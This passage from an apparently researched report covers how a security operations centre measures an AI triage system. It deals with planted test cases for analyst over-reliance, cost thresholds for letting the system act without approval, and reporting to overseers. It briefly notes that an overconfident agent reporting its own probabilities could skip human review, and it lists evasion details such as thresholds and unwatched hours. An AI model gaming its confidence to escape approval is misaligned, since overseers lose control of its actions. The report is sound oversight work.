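Analysts who know that some proposals are deliberately wrong may reject more proposals of every kind, and the SOC would mistake this for skill at catching errors. The test includes correct proposals to detect this, because a suspicious analyst will reject some of those too. Using the results for discipline would make the problem worse. The SOC should tell analysts that it runs such tests, but not when, and should plant few enough wrong proposals that errors don't become noticeably more common.

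Planted cases also take time from real ones. An analyst could spend 15 minutes investigating a planted case while a real intruder is active. The SOC can limit this risk by pausing the test during an incident and running some of it in training sessions, although people are likely to be more careful in training.

Training sessions make it easy to ask analysts for a verdict before showing them the system's proposal, as in the blind review that the SOC uses for ground truth. Suppose analysts judge 15 of 20 cases correctly alone and 12 after seeing a wrong proposal. They accepted eight wrong proposals, but they had already reached the wrong answer alone in five of those cases. Clearer evidence might help with those five, and a less persuasive proposal with the other three. The SOC shouldn't ask for a first verdict in every test, because committing to an answer may make analysts more careful than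 they are in ordinary work.

The release of a new model version is a good time to test whether reviewers correct errors. In a chess experiment that Liu reanalysed, the quality of the AI's advice dropped from 80% to 20% partway through for some players. Their share of good moves fell from 70% to 21% over the next five trials and recovered only to 33% in the five after that. The moves they chose before seeing advice showed no comparable drop; they had learned to trust the AI and were slow to stop. Few software updates would reduce quality that much, but analysts who have worked with a reliable version for a year may be just as slow to notice a new kind of error.

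Planted cases can also show whether training works. Some practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed proposed regular awareness training against over-reliance. In another of Liu's five studies, a tutorial on logical reasoning made people better at judging their own performance, but they did no better when the AI was wrong. A SOC that evaluated its training with a questionnaire could easily miss this lack of improvement.

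### Review time and workload limits

The intervention log records how long each review took. An analyst who approved an isolation four seconds after opening the case can't have read three sets of logs. Very short reviews are therefore a useful warning that the analyst may not have checked the evidence, and they are easy to find in the log.

Longer reviews aren't necessarily better. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between the total time people spent and their accuracy, and right and wrong answers both took 55 seconds on average. After adjusting for other differences between participants, they found that slower people were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but also "corrected" more figures that were already right. An experienced analyst may recognise planned maintenance in 20 seconds, while a beginner may spend ten minutes and get it wrong. If a SOC set a minimum review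 time, analysts could meet it by leaving the case open while they did something else, so review time is more useful for choosing which cases to check than as a target.

It also helps to compare the time available with the time the work requires. The register allows 15 minutes to correct a wrong isolation of a payroll server, which is enough for a quick check but not for a thorough investigation. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts gave up a correct judgement in about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but their errors were larger when they were short of time.

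Limiting how much one analyst reviews in a shift is a common-sense protection against fatigue. The right limit is hard to know in advance, but a SOC can look for it in its own log. Suppose 18 of the 36 wrong proposals reached analysts early in their shifts and 18 arrived late, and analysts accepted four of the early ones and ten of the late ones. The over-reliance rate would be 22% early and 56% late. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time, so the SOC would need another month or two of data. It should also check whether late proposals are harder, for example because maintenance runs at night. Any limit has to count all of an analyst's work, because fifty isolation proposals a month is fewer than two a day.

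The main drawback of a limit is that some cases go unreviewed. Suppose ten of the 50 proposals get no reviewer and the system carries them out. About seven of those would be wrong. To keep the month's total to no more than 14 harmless servers isolated, analysts would have to accept fewer than 24% of the wrong proposals among the other 40, compared with 39% when they review all 50. If the ten proposals waited for the next shift instead, about three servers under attack would stay connected until then.

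## Deciding what the system may do without approval

When analysts can't review every proposal, the SOC has to choose which ones the system may carry out alone. It should make that choice separately for each use case, because the harm a mistake can do and the system's record both vary. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil companies, compares an AI agent to an employee who can do a task but still needs a signature. The paper rates an agent's ability separately from its permission, so the owner can tighten or loosen permission without reassessing ability.

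### Four stages

| Stage | If nobody responds | Errors people can still prevent | What the SOC can still measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only: a person carries out every action | Nothing happens | Wrong actions | Wrong proposals, and how often people follow them |
| Approval: the system acts once a person agrees | Nothing happens | Wrong actions | Wrong proposals, over-reliance and under-reliance |
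| Veto: the system acts after a set delay unless a person stops it | The system acts | Wrong actions that someone notices in time | Vetoes, and notices that nobody opened |
| Later sampling: the system acts at once | The system acts | None, though people can shorten the harm | Wrong actions, from samples and complaints |

Approval and veto work similarly when analysts are reading notices, but if nobody reads a veto notice, such as overnight, the isolation goes ahead automatically. A SOC that uses vetoes therefore has to log which notices someone opened. If analysts instead review only a sample of actions afterward, the SOC can no longer measure over-reliance, because nobody judges a proposal before the system acts. It also loses some ground truth. An isolation may cut off an intruder before they do anything unmistakable, so a correct action can look unconfirmed.

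The four stages prevent missed threats only if somebody also reviews the system's decisions not to act. The system therefore needs two permissions in each use case, one to act and one not to act. In the example month, it needed approval to isolate a server, but its decisions to leave a server connected were already at the sampling stage, and analysts checked 30 of those 150 decisions.

Published schemes divide levels of autonomy differently. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) uses five levels, from manual work to full autonomy. Zheng and colleagues also use five, but their middle level allows an action if a person either approves it or can reverse it. These are different stages for a SOC, because only approval lets a person stop a mistake before it happens.

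A product can also act without approval when its setting appears to require it. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes a "full" setting, under which Defender acts by itself, and a "semi" setting, under which it asks for approval. But Microsoft says that Defender's automatic attack disruption, which contains devices and disables accounts during an attack, needs no manual approval even on devices set to "semi". A SOC should test what its product does before it writes "approval" in the register.

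### When acting is worth the risk

Let p be the probability that a case is a real threat, C_FP the cost of acting wrongly, and C_FN the cost of wrongly not acting. Then

expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × C_FP

expected cost of not acting = p × C_FN.

Acting is cheaper when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

This is a special case of a rule that Elkan derived in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) for any two-way decision. The following two examples use invented costs.

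| | Laptop | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of isolating it wrongly | $200 | $50,000 |
| Cost of leaving an attack alone | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Threshold for acting | 200 / 20,200 = 1% | 50,000 / 250,000 = 20% |

If 100 laptops each have a 2% chance of being under attack, isolating them all wastes about $19,600 and saves about $40,000. The SOC should isolate them even though about 98 are probably not under attack. Isolating 100 payment servers with the same 2% chance would waste $4.9 million to save $400,000.

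The more acceptable type of error can differ between use cases. Bursztein (2018) explains in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* that Gmail's filter lets through more spam to avoid hiding good mail, whereas account recovery should refuse a real owner rather than admit a hacker.

By this reasoning, some popular standards are very strict. Microsoft reports, from its own production data, that the detectors behind attack disruption maintain at least 99% precision. IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026) quotes an architect at Dariel, a technology company, who suggests that managers might accept errors in 1% or 2% of automatic actions. That may be sensible for a payment server, but on a laptop, a system held to 99% precision would ignore many cases in which acting was clearly the better choice. Microsoft's page gives no figure for the attacks its system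 leaves alone.

### What the formula assumes

Above all, the formula assumes that the system's probabilities are accurate. Suppose the system gives 100 payment servers a 60% chance of being under attack, but only 15 are. Following the formula would mean isolating all 100, which would cost $4.25 million in needless outages, compared with $3 million in damage from leaving them alone.

To check whether the system's probabilities are accurate, the SOC can group past decisions by the probability the system gave and see what share of each group were real threats. Elkan notes that some classifiers give probabilities that are too extreme but still rank cases well. If so, the SOC can keep the ranking and set the cut-off from its own results. Low thresholds are the hardest to check because there are so few attacks to count. In 400 laptop cases, there would be about two attacks if the true probability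 were 0.5%, and about eight if it were 2%.

Probabilities also go wrong when a system moves to a network with a different base rate. If the mix within threats and within harmless cases stays the same, the correction is

new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds),

where odds are p / (1 − p). Suppose a system learned from data in which half the cases were attacks, and it reports 80%. On the example company's servers, where one case in ten is an attack, that means 31%, which is enough to isolate a payment server. Where one case in 50 is an attack, it means 7.5%, which isn't.

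The costs must also share a baseline. Isolating a payment server stops payments whether or not there was an attack. If the $200,000 is the total loss from an attack, rather than the loss beyond the outage, isolation costs $50,000 either way and the threshold becomes 50,000 / 200,000, or 25%. Costs also vary. On the busiest shopping day, a wrong isolation might cost $150,000, which would raise the original threshold to 43%. The formula also treats errors as independent, but one bad update can isolate every payment server at once and leave no spare.

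### Adding the cost of waiting

Approval is a third option, with costs of its own. Analysts' time costs money, attackers use the delay, and analysts make mistakes. If r is the cost of a review, w the chance that the attacker does the damage before the analyst decides, m the share of real threats that analysts reject and a the share of false ones they accept, then

expected cost of asking = r + p × C_FN × [w + (1 − w) × m] + (1 − p) × C_FP × a.

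Most of these numbers come from the example month. Of the 50 proposals, 14 were right, so p is 28% on average. Analysts rejected 14% of the justified isolations and accepted 39% of the wrong ones. Assuming a review costs $100, w is 10%, and the payment server's costs apply, the expected costs per proposal are as follows.

| Option | Expected cost per proposal |
|---|---|
| Leave the server connected | $56,000 |
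| Isolate it at once | $36,000 |
| Ask an analyst first | About $27,000 |

Letting a system act when it is wrong 72% of the time is still better than doing nothing, and asking for approval first is better than either. Asking has the lowest expected loss until the chance of damage during the wait (w) reaches nearly 30%. If w is 10%, asking is best when the system has between about an 11% and a 40% chance of being right. Below that range the server should stay connected, and above it the system should disconnect the server at once.

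For the laptop, asking an analyst for approval is never the cheapest option, even if the analyst answers instantly. The review costs half as much as the mistake it might prevent, and analysts would also wrongly dismiss one in seven real attacks.

The server result is uncertain, however, because the 14% comes from two rejections and its interval reaches 40%. At 40%, asking for approval would cost about $40,000 per proposal, and the SOC would do better to let the system act.

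If approval depends on a range like 11% to 40% and the agent reports the probability itself, an overconfident agent can also act without review. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, tells operators to decide when an agent needs approval rather than leave that to the agent. The SOC can prevent the problem by requiring approval for named machines, whatever the probability.

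### Sample rules for promotion and withdrawal

The rules below determine whether the system may act without approval. They apply to the decisions one software version made in the last three months. Acting is worthwhile only while the share of wrong actions stays below the break-even share, which is 100% minus the threshold.

| Measure | Remove approval if | Restore approval if |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | The upper 95% bound on their share is below the break-even share | The bound is above it two months running, or one wrong action does serious harm |
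| Review coverage | Analysts reviewed at least 95% of proposals | Analysts check fewer actions than the agreed random sample |
| Interventions | Right rejections saved less than approval cost in time, delay and mistaken rejections | Sampled cases show that asking would now be cheaper |

Using the upper bound means the system gets more freedom only when there is enough evidence that it makes few errors. The three-month window keeps one quiet month from widening the interval so much that the system loses that freedom. A SOC can also require more evidence at each stage, such as 50 actions before a veto replaces approval and 200 before sampling replaces the veto. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) similarly requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each level of autonomy, though this is a design requirement and not a finding.

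Practitioners give looser advice. Aaron Bugal of Sophos recommends reviewing an autonomous system's decisions closely for the first 90 to 180 days, PCQuest reports. *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, written for Help Net Security by a contributor from the vendor Exaforce, describes teams that widen autonomy one category of alert at a time as the system builds a record of accuracy. Setting the length of the review by number of decisions is safer than setting it by days, because in 180 days the example company would see about 120 attacks on servers, but a small firm might see two.

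For the example month, suppose that quarantining a good email costs $10 and delivering a malicious one costs $90 on average. Suppose also that accounts have the same costs as the laptop, and that all servers have the same costs as the payment server. We use the month in place of the full window.

| | Email quarantine | Account suspension | Server isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10% | 1% | 20% |
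| Wrong actions | 90 of 9,890 (0.9%) | 95 of 140 (68%) | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| Upper bound | 1.1% | 75% | 83% |
| Break-even share | 90% | 99% | 80% |
| May act without approval | Yes | Yes | No |

Server isolation would pass on the observed 72% but fails on the upper bound. It also fails the intervention test, because requiring approval saved about $455,000 net that month. Analysts' 22 correct rejections saved $1.1 million, while their two mistaken rejections cost $400,000, delays in isolating 12 attacked servers cost an expected $240,000, and the reviews cost $5,000.

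The system already quarantines emails and suspends accounts without approval, so the company must decide whether to require it again. For email, even one minute of review per quarantine would take 165 hours a month to prevent 90 short delays. For accounts, 140 reviews would cost $14,000. If analysts accepted 39% of the wrong suspensions, as they did with servers, the reviews would prevent 58 of them, saving $11,600 at $200 each. Unlocking accounts faster would help the 95 wrongly suspended employees more. However, the $200 covers only the company's loss, and the register should still require approval for exceptions such as an on-call doctor's account.

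In the second example month, new logins raised the number of wrong suspensions to 855. If the system again caught 45 intruders, 95% of its suspensions were wrong, with an upper bound of 96%. Suspending accounts without approval still passes the rule if each wrong suspension costs $200. But 855 lockouts might overwhelm the help desk and raise that cost, and above about $800 the rule would require approval again. The hourly limits in the register, such as five accounts per hour, catch this kind of surge sooner. When the system reaches a limit, it should need approval for further suspensions until someone finds the cause.

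Deciding when the system may take no action without approval requires a different test, which compares the cost of a review with the expected loss from skipping it. Of the 150 servers left connected, 4% were under attack, so the expected loss per decision was $8,000, while a review costs $100. Analysts already review 30 of these servers and should review the other 120 too, which would take about 150 hours a month at 75 minutes each. For accounts left active, the expected loss is about $116, close to the cost of a review, but the upper bound is $271, so the SOC should review more of them, starting with the logins the system rated most suspicious. For delivered emails, the expected loss is about 20 cents, so reviewing a small random sample is enough.

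### What a model update resets

The old version's count of wrong actions, the check on its probabilities and the results of planted cases should not carry over to a new version, because a reported probability of 30% may no longer mean the same thing and analysts may not recognise the new version's mistakes. The costs, the hourly limits and the record of how quickly analysts answer can carry over.

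In the meantime, the SOC can keep automatic protection by letting the old version act while the new one only logs what it would have done. Microsoft similarly validates new attack-disruption detectors in an audit mode, then releases them gradually. Under the five countries' guidance, developers should also provide a way to return to a version known to behave well. If a vendor replaces a hosted model without offering the old one, use cases with high-impact actions should require approval again from the day of the change.

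Server isolation needs a three-month window because the system proposes only 50 isolations a month, but monthly updates would reset the window before it finished. The SOC can recover some evidence by replaying stored cases, or ask the vendor to keep one version for longer. Otherwise, isolating a server will always require human approval, however good the system is. Data feeds change daily, which is too often for a full reset each time, so hourly limits have to contain the errors those changes cause.

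### Is approval too slow?

The argument for removing approval rests largely on breakout time, the time an attacker takes to move from one compromised machine to another. CrowdStrike put the 2025 average for criminals at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds, according to CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks*. CrowdStrike sells automated defence, and nearly everyone CRN quotes sells security products or services. Even so, Gonen Fink of Palo Alto Networks proposed full automation only for known threats.

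MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) makes a more persuasive case for acting without approval, although its author, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, dismisses AI-driven "machine speed" attacks as marketing and notes that breakout times were falling before generative AI became widespread. He argues that the 29 minutes have to cover everything from the first alert to containment, and that organisations often lose the time after the SOC has declared an incident. For alerts that are rarely false, such as attempts to steal stored passwords, he wants machines isolated and credentials locked immediately, because a company can reconnect a laptop but can't undo a ransomware attack. Ordinary detection rules can trigger these actions, so his argument supports acting without approval more than it supports using AI.

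His view that AI-run attacks are extremely rare may not hold for long. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Agentic AI is increasing the pressure on organizations to reduce cyber risk*, Dan Jones counts more than 17,000 attacker actions in under five days, or over two a minute, with no human directing them. Jones advises Tanium, which sells security software, and he mainly recommends fixing weaknesses before an attack.

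On the other side, the five countries' guidance says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks, and that no agent should take a high-impact action without prior human approval. The five countries have nothing to sell, but their guidance covers AI agents in general and is supported by scenarios, not measured errors from SOCs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre co-wrote the guidance in May, but by July the centre was planning defensive agents that could work "without necessarily needing human intervention", in the words of Computer Weekly. CPO Magazine describes automated breach mitigation as a much longer-term goal of that plan than detection, so the two positions may differ mainly in timing.

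The best measurements in favor of requiring approval are the error rates in the 2026 tests. Amazon's own agent wrongly flagged 26.6% of harmless cases in SIR-Bench, a figure Amazon had no reason to exaggerate. Tsegai and colleagues found high miss rates, but those are a reason to review dismissals, not to require approval for actions.

In a survey by Darktrace, which sells defensive AI, only 14% of security professionals said they let AI act without approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* reports that vendors at a June trade show also insisted on human checks, though vendors have an interest in reassuring the analysts who will use their products. Yet SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes a product, on sale since July, that acts by itself to contain high-confidence threats to accounts.

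Neither side has measured the chance that damage happens during the wait for approval, which is the number that matters most in deciding whether to require it. Breakout time is a poor substitute because it measures how long an attacker takes to reach a second machine, which isn't yet theft or encryption, and the fast cases are lost in an average. A SOC can estimate the chance from its own incidents by comparing when the damage began with when an approval would have arrived. In the sample log entry, the analyst decided 13 minutes after the proposal. If nobody answers at night, the chance could easily pass three in ten, so the same server could need approval during the day and automatic isolation at night.

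The system can often take a milder action first instead of either acting in full or waiting for approval. Bugal suggests reversible restrictions during an investigation, and Microsoft puts a time limit on its automatic isolations. Suppose the system could block a payment server's outside connections for 15 minutes, and a mistaken block cost $5,000. The minimum share of actions that must be correct for automation to be worthwhile would fall from 20% to 2.4%, or to 4.8% if the block prevented only half of the damage. Even at 4.8%, blocking would be worthwhile with up to 95% of the blocks wrong, and the upper bound on the error rate of the system's proposals is 83%. The system could therefore block the connections immediately and leave the full isolation to an analyst.

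## Reporting the measures to those who oversee the system

The people who decide what an AI system may do on its own need figures they can read and check. No official text specifies exactly what a SOC should report. NIST's draft profile comes closest, but it is only advice. A US government memorandum binds only federal agencies. The EU's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR, bind companies, but most SOC tools fall outside the relevant provisions.

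### NIST's draft profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of outcomes that a security programme should achieve. The draft Cyber AI Profile by Megas and colleagues adds advice about AI to each outcome. Three entries on AI-enabled defence concern error rates and human review.

| Entry | Outcome | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| GV.OV-03 | The organisation evaluates how well it manages risk | Measure precision, recall and human override rates |
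| GV.OV-01 | The organisation reviews the results of its strategy | Check that AI reduces false positives without causing missed detections |
| GV.PO-01 | The organisation has a policy and enforces it | Set rules for AI's defensive actions, including human review for both kinds of error before risk decisions |

The draft labels all three as "sample" considerations, and none calls for results by use case. In the example month, people overrode 180 of the system's 101,200 decisions. The company could therefore meet the wording of GV.OV-03 by reporting an overall precision of 98%, recall of 98% and override rate of 0.2%. For server isolation, the figures are 28%, 70% and 12.5%. The draft also gives no denominator for the override rate, and the Australian standard gives none for its count of needed interventions.

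GV.OV-01 asks for more work than its wording suggests, because a SOC can't check for missed detections without investigating alerts that the system closed.

Megas and colleagues also recommend making a person responsible for what an AI system does, including automated blocking. They suggest using AI to draft reports, as long as a person reviews the content before the organisation changes how it manages risk.

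The wording may still change. Comments on the December 2025 draft closed in January 2026, and NIST planned to release a fuller draft later in the year. In April, according to the slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), NIST was considering four options for the priority levels attached to each entry, including dropping them. The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists no later draft and gives the status as "Reviewing Comments". The page's new name follows an executive order directing agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

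A law firm's article on Mondaq, *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, predicts that regulators and plaintiffs could treat the profile as a benchmark for reasonable security even though it isn't binding. The prediction is plausible, although law firms sell advice on such risks. A SOC that already reports by use case can add precision and override rates with very little extra work.

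### The US memorandum for federal agencies

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. It classes a use as high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on areas such as people's rights, their health and safety, or critical infrastructure.

Whether a SOC tool qualifies as high-impact depends mostly on what it protects. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure and control of access to government facilities, but cybersecurity is not a category on the list. A tool that can isolate the servers behind an emergency call system would probably qualify, and one that quarantines newsletters would not. The memorandum does not cover ordinary detection rules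 because its definition of AI excludes software that follows only human-written rules.

For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it afterwards with periodic human review, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. They must also reassess the impact after a significant modification. The memorandum doesn't prescribe an error rate or a count of interventions, but its description of AI risk includes cases where a system "silently declines to take an action". A wrongly closed alert fits that description, so an agency that monitored only false positives would miss this risk.

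Human approval isn't required for every action. According to a footnote, it would be impracticable when an automated safety mechanism has to act immediately to prevent harm, though the agency must still decide what oversight is appropriate. An agency could use this argument to justify isolating a server at night without approval.

Human approval doesn't settle whether a use is high-impact, because under the memorandum a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The government's personnel office took a more lenient view in its August 2026 guidance on hiring. According to ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring*, the guidance said that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an authorised official independently reviews the supporting data and evaluates the reasoning. An agency that applied this test to its SOC would need evidence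 that the reviews were independent. A log full of four-second approvals or a high over-reliance rate would be evidence that they were not.

The memorandum requires agencies to list their AI by use case, but its use cases are broader than those in a SOC's decision register. The Department of Labor's only high-impact entry, for example, is a tool that removes personal information. An agency could list all its alert triage as one use case and report one pooled rate. The memorandum encourages joint approval only for uses with similar contexts and risks, which is a good reason to treat email quarantine and server isolation as separate use cases.

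Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt these practices or stop the use. A few of the 28 agencies that reporters contacted appeared to have missed the deadline entirely, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. NASA said that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that monitoring was still in development and that nobody had completed an independent review. An overseer should therefore ask for the monitoring results as well as a statement that monitoring exists.

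### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties cover systems it classes as high-risk, and they don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Five of the Act's articles concern measurement. In the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

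| Article | Who must act | Duty | Related SOC record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system to log relevant events automatically | Decision log |
| 14 | Provider, and deployer where the provider assigns measures to it | Enable people to understand, disregard, override and stop the system, and to stay aware of automation bias | Interventions and over-reliance rate |
| 15 | Provider | Achieve appropriate accuracy, and declare the levels and metrics in the instructions | Error rates |
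| 26 | Deployer | Assign trained people with authority, monitor the system, keep logs for at least six months | Review coverage and intervention log |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | Error rates over time |

A provider could comply with all five articles without publishing error rates by use case or counting interventions. Article 15 leaves the choice of metric open, and Article 14 concerns whether people can override the system, not how often they do. Six months of logs would also be too short for a SOC, because breaches can take longer than that to discover, and by then the record of a wrongly closed alert could be gone.

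Most SOC tools are probably not high-risk under the Act. The closest category is safety components in critical infrastructure, such as digital networks and the supply of water or electricity. But under recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law and don't create rules. A product that detects intruders and also controls pumps at a waterworks might not qualify for this exclusion, because it isn't intended solely for cybersecurity.

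A security tool can also be high-risk under the Act's employment category, which includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate the behaviour of people at work. Recital 55 doesn't cover that category. Some security tools give each employee a risk score based on their logins, downloads and working hours. Such a tool is likely to be high-risk if the provider sells it for assessing staff, but its status is less clear if it only looks for stolen accounts. In the example company, email quarantine and server isolation are almost certainly outside the high-risk rules, and account suspension probably is too, unless managers start using its scores in disciplinary cases.

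### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Recital 71 mentions security and fraud prevention as purposes for which a law may authorise such decisions, but a company can't use that exception without such a law.

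Of the three use cases, only account suspension is clearly a decision about a person. Losing access for a few hours is probably not significant enough to fall under Article 22, but losing a bank account or the account through which someone earns a living could be. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. The court found that human involvement in those decisions was little more than symbolic. A company that relies on human review to stay outside Article 22 therefore needs more than a record that someone approved the decision.

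When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the affected person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. "Intervention" has a different meaning in the SOC's log. If an analyst re-examines a suspension and keeps it in place, the employee has had the human intervention required under the GDPR, but the SOC records only a review. The SOC should therefore also record how many people asked for a review and how long they waited.

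### A one-page report

The law doesn't supply a format, so the SOC can build one from its decision register and intervention log. The top of the page gives the month, the software version and the date the SOC last updated the ground truth. The first table covers the system's errors before anyone corrected them. The sources of ground truth, and the email and account figures in the second table, are new inventions for this example.

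| Use case | Decisions | False positive rate (95% interval) | False negative rate (95% interval) | Source of ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email quarantine | 100,000 | 90 of 90,000: 0.1% (0.08–0.12%) | 200 of 10,000: 2% (1.7–2.3%) | Second scan of every message after 30 days |
| Account suspension | 1,000 | 95 of 950: 10% (8–12%) | 5 of 50: 10% (4–21%) | Every account owner asked about the login |
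| Server isolation | 200 | 36 of 180: 20% (15–26%) | 6 of 20: 30% (15–52%) | Specialists examined every server |

Few SOCs could check every case. A SOC that sampled its closed alerts would put the sample size in the last column and a much wider interval beside the rate. For the sample of 500 closed alerts described earlier, the entry would be "about 40% (8–71%)". The sources also differ in quality. A second scan finds threats that the mail industry has learned to recognise since the first scan, but misses those nobody recognises yet, so the 2% for email is more likely than the 30% for servers to be too low.

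The second table covers what people did about the decisions.

| Use case | Reviewed | Interventions | Correct interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email quarantine | 150 of 9,890 quarantined; 500 of 90,110 delivered | 62 released; 1 withdrawn | 60; 1 |
| Account suspension | 120 of 140 suspended; 86 of 860 left active | 92 restored; 0 suspended | 90; 0 |
| Server isolation | 50 of 50 proposals to isolate; 30 of 150 left connected | 24 rejected; 1 isolated | 22; 1 |

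Each cell has two entries because reviewing an action and reviewing a decision not to act find different errors.

The last part of the page lists changes since the previous report. The example month is the first, so the entries below are for the second month.

| Use case | What changed | Effect on false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Email quarantine | The mail provider's new filter halved harmless email | 0.08%, from 0.1%; could be chance |
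| Account suspension | A new cloud service brought ten times as many harmless logins | 9%, from 10%; could be chance. Wrong suspensions rose from 95 to 855 |
| Server isolation | Nothing | 18.9%, from 20%; could be chance |

This part should include changes in how the SOC counts. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA's public list of AI uses grew from 18 to 425 in a year, and that the agency attributed the rise to a change in reporting, not in actual use. A reader who saw only the two totals would think NASA had adopted AI extraordinarily fast.

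### What each reader should ask

Analysts and the staff who run the servers can use the page to find problems to fix. If one maintenance job did cause 24 of the 36 wrong isolations, giving the system access to the maintenance calendar could reduce the false positive rate for servers to about 7%. The account row shows that the system suspended 95 innocent employees and analysts restored 90. Somebody should find out what happened to the other five, and this is more urgent than the server problem.

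The security chief has to decide whether to change what the system may do and where analysts should spend their time. She should ask for the error rates both before and after review. Of the 50 compromised accounts, five were active before review and seven after it, because analysts let two intruders back into suspended accounts. The intruders may have phoned the help desk and pretended to be the owners, so the help desk may need a better way to check who is calling. She should also ask why nobody reviewed 120 of the servers that the system left connected.

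A board shouldn't have to interpret a confidence interval. A draft that NIST announced in *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) recommends describing technology risks to executives in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other risks. With the invented costs used earlier, isolating 14 harmless servers after review cost the company $700,000, leaving seven attacked servers connected cost $1.4 million, and waiting for approval added an expected $240,000. Directors can use these figures to ask whether the system still saves more than it costs, who answers for its mistakes, and what result would make management take away its permission to act. They should also ask how wrong the figures could be. The miss rate for servers could plausibly be as low as 15% or as high as 52%. If a decision would differ between those two rates, it needs more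 evidence first.

An auditor should recalculate the figures on the page from the records. She could start with manual isolations in the endpoint software and check whether each one that reversed an AI decision appears in the intervention log. This finds interventions missing from the log, which sampling the log can't do. She should then check that the use case boundaries haven't changed, that expired approval requests aren't counted as rejections, and that nobody established the ground truth for their own reviews. M-25-21 similarly requires that someone who didn't help develop the system review its impact assessment.

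### What to demand from a vendor

In the example month, the system made 432 errors in 101,200 decisions, so its vendor could truthfully advertise 99.6% accuracy even though the system missed three in ten attacks on servers. A buyer who sees only the accuracy figure should ask for the following.

1. The number of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for each use case.
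2. What the vendor counted as one case (an event, an alert, an incident or a decision).
3. Who established the right answers, and whether they had already seen the system's verdict.
4. How many cases the system left undecided, and whether the vendor counted them as errors.
5. Where the test cases came from, and whether anyone used them to train or adjust the system.
6. Which version and settings the vendor tested, and whether customers get the same ones.

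The first item is the most useful because a buyer can calculate every common measure and its interval from those four numbers. A claim of zero false positives means little without the number of harmless cases. The buyer can also adjust the results for its own base rate. The system in the first worked example had a precision of 27%, but its precision would be 95% in a test where half the alerts were threats.

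Vendors can reasonably refuse to hand over customers' data, but counts by use case don't reveal any customer's logs. A vendor that doesn't have the counts hasn't measured the product well enough to support its claim. If a vendor won't supply the counts, the buyer can run its own test. M-25-21 tells agencies without access to a model to query the service and observe the results, or to give the vendor test data and get the results. Querying the service is safer, because a vendor that holds the test cases could adjust its product to them. The example company could replay the 240 server attacks it sees in a year, together with a few hundred harmless cases, and hold back some of each to test the next version.

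The contract should then guarantee that the buyer gets the same information in later months. At minimum, the buyer needs notice before the model changes and the right to export every decision with its evidence and to repeat the test. Without the export, the SOC couldn't fill in either of the first two tables.

### What to keep out of the published version

Some companies will want to publish part of the report for customers, or for employees whose accounts the system can suspend. The error rate for a whole use case gives an attacker little help and is safer to publish than the details behind it. An attacker who learns that the system misses 30% of attacks on servers still doesn't know which attacks it misses, although the figure could make the company look like an easy target.

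| Detail | How an attacker could use it |
|---|---|
| Miss rates by detection rule or attack technique | Choose a technique that the system usually misses |
| Hours when nobody watches the decisions | Attack at those times |
| Probability thresholds | Keep activity just below them |
| Hourly limits on automatic actions | Trigger five account suspensions, then attack a sixth account while the system waits for approval |
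| Causes of wrong isolations | Imitate them so that the company disconnects its own payment server |
| Evidence the system can't see | Work where it has no logs |

The example company could publish false positive rates, review coverage and the number of cases for each use case, but give miss rates only as broad ranges and after a delay of several months. It should also remove the names of analysts, employees and individual servers. The board and the auditor still need the full page, including the miss rates, because the company could otherwise use security as an excuse to hide a bad result. The published version can list the kinds of detail it omits and name the person outside the SOC who has checked them.
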